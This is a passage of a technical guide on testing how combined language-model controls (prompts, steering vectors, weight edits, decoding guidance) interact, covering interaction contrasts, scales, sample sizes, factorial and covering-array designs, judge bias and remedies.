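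Weng and colleagues guided GPT-2 Large towards text that was both political and non-toxic, using 7,500 prompts.

| Guidance | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 2.6% | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political | 24.4% | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.344 | 29.7 |

The interaction contrasts are small, at +1.4 percentage points for toxicity and +0.012 for the political score. Perplexity rose slightly less than it would have if the effects were additive. This is about as close as any two-control result comes to combining without interference, but GPT-2 Large is a 2019 model with under a billion parameters. The attributes were also easy to combine, since the researchers found no significant negative correlation between them in the prompt dataset.

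Looking ahead for each attribute separately can miss conflicts between them. Suppose half the possible continuations are polite but false, and the other half are true but rude. Each attribute has a 50% chance, so multiplying the chances gives 25%, although no continuation has both. Multiplying the scores within each continuation before averaging correctly gives zero. The TRACE paper describes both calculations as if they were the same.

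Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, studied overlapping guides. For example, a guide for a child's tone also makes text informal, which weakens a guide for formality. They created such a conflict in Llama 2 7B by combining a prompt for positive film reviews with a non-toxicity prompt that also asked for slightly negative sentiment. Their method, which adjusts each guide's weight token by token, scored 0.556 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.533 for a plain weighted sum.

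They attribute the gain to reduced conflict, but the planted conflict seems to have done very little harm. When they changed the non-toxicity prompt to ask for slightly positive sentiment, the plain sum's score rose by only about 0.6 percentage points. They didn't score toxicity in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the output stayed non-toxic.

Some newer methods choose between whole passages instead of tokens. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method that generates several candidates for the next sentence or paragraph and keeps the one that a reward model (a model trained to rate text) scores highest. Guidance from a single reward model improved helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness together, compared with the unguided model.

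When each aim has its own reward model, the scores may have different scales. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 and honesty from 0 to 1, a combined score with equal weights depends almost entirely on helpfulness. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the scores within each batch of candidates before weighting them. Its method scored 0.797 on a harmonic measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against 0.750 for the best competing method, and refused least often. Measuring interference would also require runs guided towards each aim alone.

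Fluency scores for these methods also need care, because comparisons can depend on the metric. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), Llama 2 70B prompted for several attributes had a perplexity of 34 without worked examples and 493 with them. Its scores on SLOR, a fluency measure that corrects for text length and rare words, were much closer, at 13.1 and 12.3.

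### Several instructions in one prompt

A prompt is the easiest way to ask for several behaviours. If a model follows instruction i with probability qᵢ and its failures are independent, it follows all k instructions with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, avoided forbidden words 95% of the time, used bullet points correctly 88% of the time and produced the right number of sentences 73% of the time. If these failures were independent, it would follow all three instructions 61% of the time.

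*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on lists of 1 to 12 instructions. A program could check all 36 kinds of instruction, which included writing exactly three paragraphs and avoiding a given letter. The table shows average success across all list lengths for six of the models.

| Model | Each instruction followed | All instructions followed | List length at which all-followed rate drops below 50% |
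|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three instructions or fewer. Newer models may be able to follow more instructions at once, and many of these instructions are stranger than those a business would give.

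Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between two instructions' failures was only 0.067. The pooled results for eight instructions are harder to interpret:

- Models followed a single instruction 70.7% of the time when it was the only one. Multiplying eight such rates gives 6.2%.
- In lists of eight, they followed each instruction 40.7% of the time. Multiplying eight of these rates gives 0.08%.
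- They actually followed all eight 5.7% of the time.

The close match between 6.2% and 5.7% is partly luck. The fall from 71% to 41% should push joint success far below 6.2%, but averaging over strong and weak models raises it again. Suppose one model in three follows each instruction 80% of the time and the others do so 21% of the time, for an average of 41%. Even if failures are fully independent, the models follow all eight instructions 5.6% of the time on average, and nearly all of that comes from the strong model. A deployer should therefore multiply rates measured on the particular model in use, in a prompt of similar length.

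Some models' failures probably cluster. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same score in both columns, which suggests that many of its answers passed or failed as a whole. It also left out the required answer tags 27% of the time, so stray reasoning text may have caused an answer to fail several checks at once.

Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulated failures, not interference between particular pairs of instructions. But if an instruction works less often whenever others are added, the others are interfering with it, even if no single one causes the drop.

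Particular pairs of instructions can also clash. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested 231 pairs and set aside 15 that were logically impossible. About 12% of the rest failed far more often than expected from each instruction's separate failure rate. That share is rough, because it falls outside the paper's own 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. The average correlation can be low even when a minority of pairs clash, but that minority still matters. At a 12% rate, about five of the 45 pairs formed by ten instructions would clash.

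The type of instruction also matters. In Vasileva's tests, models almost always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only instruction, but their success rate averaged 54% across all list lengths. Their success rate at avoiding a forbidden word fell only from 98% to 90%. For the customer-service company, a model given many instructions should therefore follow a ban on naming competitors more reliably than a requirement to write exactly three sentences.

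Models follow rules less reliably when a prompt contains more of them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes tests of five models with 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. The decline isn't always steady. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier study of 20 models in which the strongest models' performance stayed high at first and then dropped sharply.

Asking the model to plan first didn't help in Vasileva's tests. Asking it to check and revise its answer raised the rate of following all instructions by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Keeping the best of five attempts added at most 22 to 24 points, less than half the gain expected if the attempts were independent, so models tend to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. Repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt takes less compute,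 and *Instruction Capacity* cites work in which this often restored success to 90–100%.

### Mixing prompts, steering and fine-tuning

Miehling and colleagues built AI Steerability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, partly to make combinations of controls easier to test. A single pipeline can combine changes to the prompt, weights, activations and decoding. They acknowledge that each part's contribution to the output is not well understood, largely because the parts interact in non-linear ways.

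In one example, Miehling and colleagues combine two controls on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. PASTA increases the model's attention to chosen words in the prompt, in this case an instruction to be truthful. DeAL searches ahead during decoding for replies that score well. Together, the two controls could balance truthful and informative answers better than either alone. The researchers suggest that PASTA gives DeAL better candidates to search. If so, the order helps, because DeAL can only choose among replies the model already produces.

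A prompt and a steering vector with the same aim can also reinforce each other. Braun and colleagues paired vectors with matching prompts and got larger changes in topic, readability and sentiment than with either method alone. At moderate steering strengths, toxicity in Llama 3.2 3B rose substantially only when they used both. A vector that seems harmless under a neutral prompt could therefore become a problem when a user's message pushes the model in the same direction.

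By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues' MAT-Steer produced a smaller improvement when added to prompt examples or fine-tuning than when used alone. This may be because each of those controls had already achieved part of the same improvement, whereas in the toxicity case, safety training may have kept toxicity low until two controls were applied together.

There is less evidence on plain steering vectors in fine-tuned models. *First-Order Steering* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that steering vectors and fine-tuning can be combined, but this doesn't show whether their effects are additive. None of these studies reports all four scores on both behaviours when a vector is paired with a prompt or fine-tuning that has a different aim. Kang and colleagues, for example, compared combined vectors with combined prompts but never used vectors and prompts together. The customer-service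 company's most likely combination, a prompt for brevity and a vector for honesty, is therefore untested.

Combining a steering vector with decoding guidance raises a practical question, because guidance often runs the same model several times per token. Suppose the vector adds an amount s to a token's log-probability. If the software applies the vector in every run, s cancels inside each difference log pᵢ − log p₀ and the final log-probability still rises by s, apart from the shared constant. If the software applies it only in the ordinary run, the rise is

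(1 − Σ λᵢ)s

With one guide at a weight of 1, the vector's effect disappears. At a weight of 1.5 the effect reverses, and at −1.5 it is 2.5 times as strong. Real vectors won't shift log-probabilities equally under every prompt, so the cancellation won't be exact. Even so, the company should apply its honesty vector in every run, and check that its software does so before attributing a weak result to the vector.

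## Testing a combination for unexpected interactions

The customer-service company has to test its brevity prompt and honesty vector together before relying on them. If it also wants a weight edit against toxicity, it will have three controls, each on or off. That gives 2³ = 8 combinations, few enough to test them all.

1. Before generating any replies, write down the behaviours to measure, the prompts, the judge and the worst acceptable score on each behaviour.
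2. Run all eight combinations on the same prompts, and run the unmodified model twice.
3. Compare the full combination with every limit.
4. Calculate the interaction contrast for each pair of controls, once with the third control off and once with it on.
5. Read the replies that failed, starting with prompts that went well under each control alone.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, a control or a strength.

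Testers should set the limits before seeing any scores. A dozen behaviours and eight combinations produce 96 scores, and anyone who has already seen them can usually find thresholds that their favourite combination meets. Some limits should be absolute, such as toxic replies to no more than 5% of provocative prompts. Others should be relative to a single intervention, such as accuracy no more than 3 points below that of the honesty vector alone. Without a relative limit, a combination could pass by beating the unmodified model even if it lost most of the accuracy gained from the honesty vector.

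The second run of the unmodified model shows how much scores differ by chance. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If the two runs differ by two points, an apparent interaction of two points may also be due to chance. Kaplan also recommends that, whenever a test finds no change, researchers state how large a change it could have missed.

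If the two contrasts for a pair in step 4 differ by more than chance, the third control is changing how the other two interact, which is a three-way interaction. If several controls change the weights, the result can also depend on the order in which they are applied, so each order counts as a separate combination.

Interactions don't carry over reliably from one model to another. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 144 ordered combinations of six defences across six language models, and found that the interactions varied with the pair, the order and the model. Changing a setting on the same model can also change the results. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same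 models' answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A company that turns off reasoning to save money should therefore repeat its tests.

### Choosing a scale

In the earlier example, the rate of toxic replies fell from 0.40 with no control to 0.20 with either control alone and 0.10 with both. The interaction contrast was +0.10, so the two controls together reduced the rate by less than additivity predicts. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because each control halves the rate and halving 0.40 twice gives 0.10.

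Bliss independence, a rule from pharmacology, gives the same answer. Let E be the share of toxic replies that a control prevents. If two controls act independently, the second can prevent only what the first has left, so

E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) − E(A)E(B)

Here each control prevents half, so the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, which matches the observed share of (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) explains that pharmacologists use this rule because a drug's effect often can't exceed 100%, and simple addition can predict that it will. Addition can fail in the same way for toxicity. If each control alone had cut the rate to 0.15, addition would have predicted a rate of −0.10 with both.

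The ratio scale has a different weakness. Its result depends on whether the company counts failures or successes. The rates of acceptable replies are 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90. Multiplying the two improvements predicts 0.80 × 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.07 for the pair, not the observed 0.90, so the pair now seems to interact. On the additive scale, counting successes only changes the sign of the contrast. Logistic regression, a common tool for yes-or-no outcomes, uses a third scale based on odds. It predicts a toxic rate of 0.086, slightly below the observed 0.10.

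The additive scale suits decisions about whether a control's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Per 1,000 provocative prompts, the second control prevents 200 toxic replies when used alone but only 100 when the first is already on. If it also slows the assistant down, the company needs to know whether preventing those 100 replies is worth the delay. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* gives a similar reason for preferring the additive scale in disease prevention, and notes that guidelines suggest reporting both scales.

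A ratio or Bliss scale suits questions about mechanism, especially when one control acts on what another has let through. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, recommends a multiplicative model for causes that act in sequence, and warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. In the toxicity example, two controls working independently would produce the contrast of +0.10, so it is no reason to search for a fault.

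Neither scale shows whether the combination is acceptable. A toxic-reply rate of 0.10 exceeds a 5% limit, even though the controls are perfectly independent by the Bliss rule. If the rate had been 0.04, an interaction on either scale wouldn't have been a reason to reject the combination. The company should choose its scale before the test and apply the absolute limit regardless of the interaction.

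### How many replies the test needs

The interaction contrast combines four measured rates, so it is noisier than any of them. With n independent replies in each cell (one combination of settings), its standard error is

√(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

where the sum runs over the four rates. For 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 the sum is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.65. With 500 replies per cell, the standard error is √(0.65 / 500), or about 0.036. An observed contrast of +0.10 then has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.17, which rules out perfect additivity but leaves the size of the interaction very uncertain.

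To plan a test, the company chooses δ, the smallest interaction it would care about. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.65 / δ²

For δ = 0.05, this gives about 2,040 replies per cell, or 8,160 across all four. Halving δ quadruples the number of replies needed. Comparing just the first two rates, 0.40 and 0.20, with the same precision would take about 1,260 replies per cell.

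Using the same prompts in every cell can reduce these numbers. The company can calculate an interaction contrast d for each prompt, scoring a toxic reply as 1 and any other reply as 0. Some prompts produce toxic replies in all four cells, which gives d = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and others produce none, which also gives d = 0. Differences in how provocative the prompts are therefore largely cancel. The average of d is the overall interaction contrast, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If replies to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3 between every two cells, the variance would fall by about 30%, and about 1,430 prompts would be enough. The correlation isn't known beforehand, so the company could first run 100 prompts in all four cells and use the measured variance of d in the formula in place of 0.65.

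Generating several replies to each prompt and averaging their scores reduces noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the second kind was usually larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the difference between two models typically has a standard error of about 6 points if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces it to 4 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2.

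Four replies to each of 500 prompts are not 2,000 independent observations, because repeating a prompt doesn't show how the model handles prompts outside the 500. The company should average the replies to each prompt and count 500 observations. It should treat paraphrases of a question the same way. Kaplan wrote two batteries of 30 questions, with six wordings of each question, and treated each battery as 30 independent units instead of 180. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors for such clustered data and a sample-size formula for comparing two models.

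### Designs for many controls

Each extra on/off control doubles the number of combinations. Five controls give 32, which may still be practical to test, but ten give 1,024. A full factorial design tests every combination. A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection, and a pairwise covering array tests just enough combinations to include all four on/off settings of every pair.

| Design for ten controls | Combinations | What it can estimate | What it can miss |
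|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every effect and interaction | Effects too small for the number of replies |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | Each control's effect and all 45 pair interactions, if larger interactions are negligible | Interactions of three or more controls, which it can mistake for smaller ones |
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | No separate effects or interactions | Failures that need three or more particular settings, and small effects |

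The figure of 128 runs comes from *Tabulated Designs*, published by NIST, the US standards agency. It lists the 128-run design for ten controls as resolution V, so the effects of pair interactions can be distinguished from one another and from the effects of single controls. A 64-run design also exists, but it is resolution IV, so some pair interactions can't be distinguished from others.

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a fractional design to test five optional changes to the architecture or training of small language models. Sengupta trained models on 16 of the 32 possible combinations, using two random seeds for each. Even at resolution V, this design mixed the interaction between any two changes with the interaction among the other three, so an apparent pair interaction could have come from the remaining three changes. Repeating the runs reduced the noise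 but couldn't separate the two effects.

One of Sengupta's changes, an extra gate on the attention output, shows why testing changes one at a time isn't enough. The gate lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.019 when added to the plain model, but raised it by 0.002 on average across the 16 combinations. Most of the other gains added up, but not fully. If three-way interactions are negligible, Muon, a training algorithm, lowered the loss by 0.063 without the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, another of the changes, but by only 0.038 with it.

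Fractional designs save less computation than the table suggests. In the 128-run design, each of the four settings of a pair appears in 32 combinations. With 64 replies per combination, that is 2,048 replies per setting, enough to detect an interaction of about 0.05 for every pair if the rates are similar to those above. The total is 8,192 replies, the same as for a full factorial with eight replies per combination, which gives about the same precision for pairs. The extra work in the full design is therefore in preparing 1,024 versions of the model instead of 128. That is easy when the controls are prompts and steering vectors that software can switch on and off, but hard when they are weight changes. In both designs, the estimate for a pair is an average over the settings of the other eight controls, so it may differ from the interaction in the version the company deploys.

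A pairwise covering array is much smaller because it only has to include each combination of settings for every pair of controls at least once. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the minimum for ten on/off controls as six tests and describes a simple way to build them. The first test has every control off. Each control is on in a different set of three of the remaining five tests, and there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five.

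| Test | Controls switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Controls A and B, for example, are both on in tests 2 and 3, only A is on in test 4, only B is on in test 5, and both are off in tests 1 and 6. If A and B together always produce gibberish, tests 2 and 3 will reveal it. But the other controls also change from test to test, so the company can't calculate the interaction between A and B. A, F and J are never all on, so a failure that needs all three would go undetected. Testing every on/off combination of every three controls takes 12 tests.

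The table also leaves out the combination with all ten controls on, which is the one the company wants to deploy. Swapping on and off throughout the table gives an equally valid set of six combinations that includes it.

Software engineers rely on covering arrays because most software faults need only one or two conditions to appear, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. It adds that testing pairs is still not enough and that nearly all failures involve one to six factors. A language model's behaviour often changes by degrees, so a harmful pair of interventions may raise a failure rate only slightly, and a third intervention may mask the rise. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial tests of neural networks have focused on coverage instead of modelling how interactions affect behaviour.

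Researchers have used all these designs on language models, but mostly to test prompts and training choices.

- *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a full factorial of 27 combinations, with three levels each of format, persona and urgency.
- *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) runs eight of the 16 combinations of four components of a coding agent. The researchers then added the combination that the single effects predicted would be best, because it wasn't among the eight.
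- *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 additions to a prompt in 21 runs, with three additions active at a time.
- Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, use a related array to test GPT-3.5 Turbo on six orders of four multiple-choice answers instead of all 24.

None of these tests involved steering vectors or knowledge edits. For ten controls, it would be reasonable to use the six tests to find major failures, then run a full factorial experiment on the three or four controls that look most troublesome.

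### Choosing a metric that can show additivity

Whether effects appear to add can also depend on the metric. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations. They wrote 50 sets of conversations, each ending with a request for five films. The conversations in a set covered the same topics but hinted at neither of two traits, just one or the other, or both. These four conditions form the same two-by-two design, although the hints weren't behavioural interventions.

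For their first metric, Yan and colleagues turned the plot summaries of the recommended films into a vector and measured its cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from the vector for the neutral conversation. In the three models they analysed this way, the distance with both hints was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two single-hint distances. They conclude that the behaviour is strictly sub-additive.

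Their second metric was the share of recommended films that GPT-4o associated with a given group. They calculated the ordinary interaction contrast on this metric and found almost no interaction. For the first trait in each pair, the 90 contrasts averaged −0.0007, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. For the second trait, three of 90 were significant.

Measuring the hints' effects as distances may explain part of the shortfall. Two neutral conversations with different wording would probably also lead to slightly different films. Suppose this incidental variation contributes 0.10 to every distance and each hint adds another 0.10. Each single-hint distance is then 0.20, and the joint distance is 0.30. Adding the single-hint distances predicts 0.40, so the result looks 25% sub-additive even though the hints' effects add exactly. The interaction contrast avoids this problem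 because it adds the baseline back. Distances also have no direction. If one hint makes the films one unit more serious and the other makes them one unit lighter, the changes cancel, but adding the distances predicts a change of two units.

The near-zero contrasts don't prove that the effects are additive either. Another contrast in the same study, with a value of 0.168, had a standard deviation of about 0.42 across conversations. With that much variation, a test on 50 conversations can reliably detect only interactions of about 0.17 or more, and correcting for multiple tests would raise that threshold. The shares also don't measure changes outside the chosen categories.

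The company should therefore base its limits on scores that show the direction of a change and have a measured baseline, such as the share of toxic replies, the share of correct answers and the number of words. Checking how far replies differ from the original model's is still useful as a warning, since it can reveal a change nobody thought to track.

### Average scores and failed aims

An overall score can be good even when one aim fails. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of misalignment, the overall score didn't change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. Geometric gain and harmonic means penalise uneven results, but they still combine several aims into one number, so every behaviour needs its own limit.

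The company should directly count the share of replies that meet all the aims, because separate averages don't show whether the failures fall on the same replies. If 80% of replies are accurate, 80% are polite and 80% are short, anywhere from 40% to 80% could be all three.

An average over prompts can also hide how many users a problem affects. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about images by changing the image, the question or both. They took the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly both unchanged and under all 40 single changes, then tried 400 joint changes on each. Fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed at least one. About 90% of the failures recurred when rerun, so chance explains few of them. The study changed inputs rather than behavioural controls, and each question had 400 chances to fail,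 so the rates don't transfer to the company's assistant.

In Wan and Wang's tests, 11% to 14% of the questions that also passed the 25 combinations of the strongest changes still failed a weaker combination, so testing the highest strengths doesn't rule out failures at lower ones. With 25 tests per question, pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. This suggests that a company should keep a record of past failures and test those combinations first.

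### Errors by model judges

Most of these tests use another language model to judge the replies. If the judge's error rates are the same in every cell, the additive contrast shrinks but doesn't change sign. Suppose the judge catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. True rates of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 are then measured as 0.39, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.135, and the contrast falls from +0.10 to +0.085. But the measured rate with both controls is about a third too high, and a small, spurious interaction appears on a ratio scale.

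Errors that differ between cells are worse. Suppose a weight edit halves toxicity from 0.40 to 0.20, and a brevity prompt doesn't affect toxicity. The judge catches 90% of toxic replies when they are long but only 60% when they are short. The measured rates are 0.36 with neither, 0.18 with the edit alone, 0.24 with the prompt alone and 0.12 with both. The company would wrongly conclude that brevity reduces toxicity, and would find an interaction of +0.06 where there is none.

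To check the judge for bias, people should label a sample of replies from every cell without knowing which controls were on. The check needs to cover each behaviour, because a judge's agreement with people can vary between them. In Yan and colleagues' study, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the labels for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age. Collecting more replies reduces random noise but can't correct a biased judge. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the tested model's variability, so extra questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

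### Many comparisons

Ten controls form 45 pairs, so testing every pair on nine behaviours requires 405 interaction contrasts. If none of the interactions were real, about 20 would still look significant at the 5% level. Yan and colleagues also tested 405 contrasts to see whether the effect of one trait depended on the other, and only 12 remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. Researchers often ignore this problem. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks aren't significant after correction.

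Before testing, the company should name a few interactions that would change its decision. It should treat any others it finds as leads to test again on new prompts.

Acceptance limits need a different rule, because a result that isn't significantly over a limit may still be over it. The combination should pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. Suppose the limit on toxic replies is 12%. If 50 of 500 independent replies are toxic, the rate is 10%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 12.2%, so the combination fails. If 204 of 2,040 are toxic, the rate is the same but the bound is 11.1%, so the combination passes. If the combination has to pass every limit, this rule needs no correction for multiple tests. A combination that truly breaks one of the limits has at most about a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing them all is no higher.

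### Untargeted behaviours and adversarial prompts

Tests should also cover behaviours that the controls don't target. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) studies whether a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others, across safety, fairness and privacy. A company that measures only toxicity, honesty and length wouldn't notice if its assistant started revealing customers' details.

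Ordinary prompts may also be too easy to reveal an interaction. If every combination gives almost no toxic replies to them, the contrast will be close to zero even if the controls interact on harder prompts. The company should therefore keep ordinary, provocative and adversarial prompts in separate sets, with separate limits. Each test also needs enough prompts, because zero failures in 300 independent replies is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

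The adversarial set should include attacks written against the full combination, because a new jailbreak may exploit the way two controls work together even if one of them blocks older jailbreaks. An attacker can try many times and keep the best result, so the company should record both the average success rate and how many prompts succeed at least once in, say, ten attempts. Deployers often stack safeguards in the hope that they fail on different inputs, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly infers this from how different the methods look instead of measuring it.

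### What to change when a combination fails

If the scores for single controls show that one control causes the harm by itself, as the honesty prompt did in the earlier example with zero interaction, separating the two controls won't help. The company should reword or weaken that control instead.

If both controls work alone but fail together, the simplest remedy is to reduce the strength of one. The company can start with the control whose intended effect can weaken the most and still be acceptable, and reduce its strength in steps until the behaviour that failed passes its test. Prompts and weight edits often have no adjustable strength, but a shorter instruction or a smaller edit may work instead.

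A gate is better when the controls are needed on different prompts. The company might apply its honesty vector only to factual questions and its detoxifying vector only to hostile messages. Both vectors would still apply to a hostile message that contains a factual question and could still interfere there, so the new test needs many such messages.

When the company needs both behaviours in the same reply, it can merge the controls into one. It could write a single instruction that says which aim takes priority, build one vector from replies that show both behaviours, or train the gates together. In Gurgurov and colleagues' tests, training the gates together worked much better than training them separately. The merged control then needs its own row of measurements.

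The company may also not need every control. The factorial test already includes each combination with one control missing, so the company can check whether a smaller combination meets every limit. If the assistant is accurate enough without the honesty vector, dropping the vector removes its side effects and its interactions with the other controls.

Whichever remedy it chooses, the company should confirm the result on prompts it hasn't used before. When several strengths are tested on the same prompts, the best score is partly luck, so a combination that barely passes may fail on new ones.
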